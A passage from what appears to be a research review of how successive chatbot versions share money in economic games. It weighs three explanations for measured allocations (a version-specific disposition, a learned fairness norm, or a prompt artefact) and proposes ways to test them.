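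Liu and colleagues also found that models with similar opinions could differ in how easily their answers changed. In one comparison, an intervention designed to override a model's answer changed 2% of answers from models that had leaned Republican since the first stage, but 10% from models that had started neutral and developed the same lean later. Two chatbot versions might likewise give the same amount in a standard dictator game but respond very differently when the game is reworded.

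If sharing works like these opinions, a change between versions could come from the example answers, even if the developer never trained the model on economic games. A new version could also inherit the change from another model, since Liu and colleagues found that a smaller model trained on a larger one's output picked up its opinions even when the output contained no opinion questions. A developer could also make the change deliberately. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the target.

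Researchers could check this for allocations by running the same games on an open model after each training stage. A model that has not yet learned to answer questions may not give usable replies, so the comparison might have to start after supervised fine-tuning.

### Three explanations and their predictions

A measured allocation could reflect a real disposition specific to one version, a learned norm for answering questions about sharing, or an artefact of the particular prompt and format, and these explanations lead to different predictions.

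| Explanation | New wordings | Real consequences | Next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version-specific disposition | Similar sharing whenever the payoffs are the same | Real money shared much as in the game | May differ, but related choices should change together |
| Learned norm | Similar sharing while the prompt looks like a question about fairness | Depends on which norm the real task brings to mind | Little change while training rewards the same answer |
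| Artefact of elicitation | Sharing changes with details that don't affect payoffs | The game predicts little | Direction of change depends on the prompt |

Different results support different explanations. GPT-4o changed how much it gave depending on what the gift was worth to the recipient, as a disposition would predict, and Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in the last round may be another example. GPT-4's habit of halving whatever sum it received looks more like following a norm. The clearest artefact is that GPT-3.5 became less consistent when only the notation for prices changed. More than one explanation can also apply to the same model, for instance if a recognisable fairness question strengthens a weak disposition.

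The predictions about real consequences are the hardest to test. Telling a chatbot that the money is real is not enough, because it can't check and has no use for the money. A better test would give the chatbot control of actual payments between two people and compare its decisions with the same snapshot's answers to an imaginary version of the task. The chatbot should not represent either person, since a norm of serving its client could hide any concern for the other person.

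Predictions about the next release are easier to check, because researchers have already tested some pairs of versions in several games. A norm of giving half fits the changes from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, including the banker's lower returns, but it does not explain why dictator gifts fell and ultimatum offers rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Both of those changes would make sense if GPT-5.1 were less inclined to share but better at predicting rejections.
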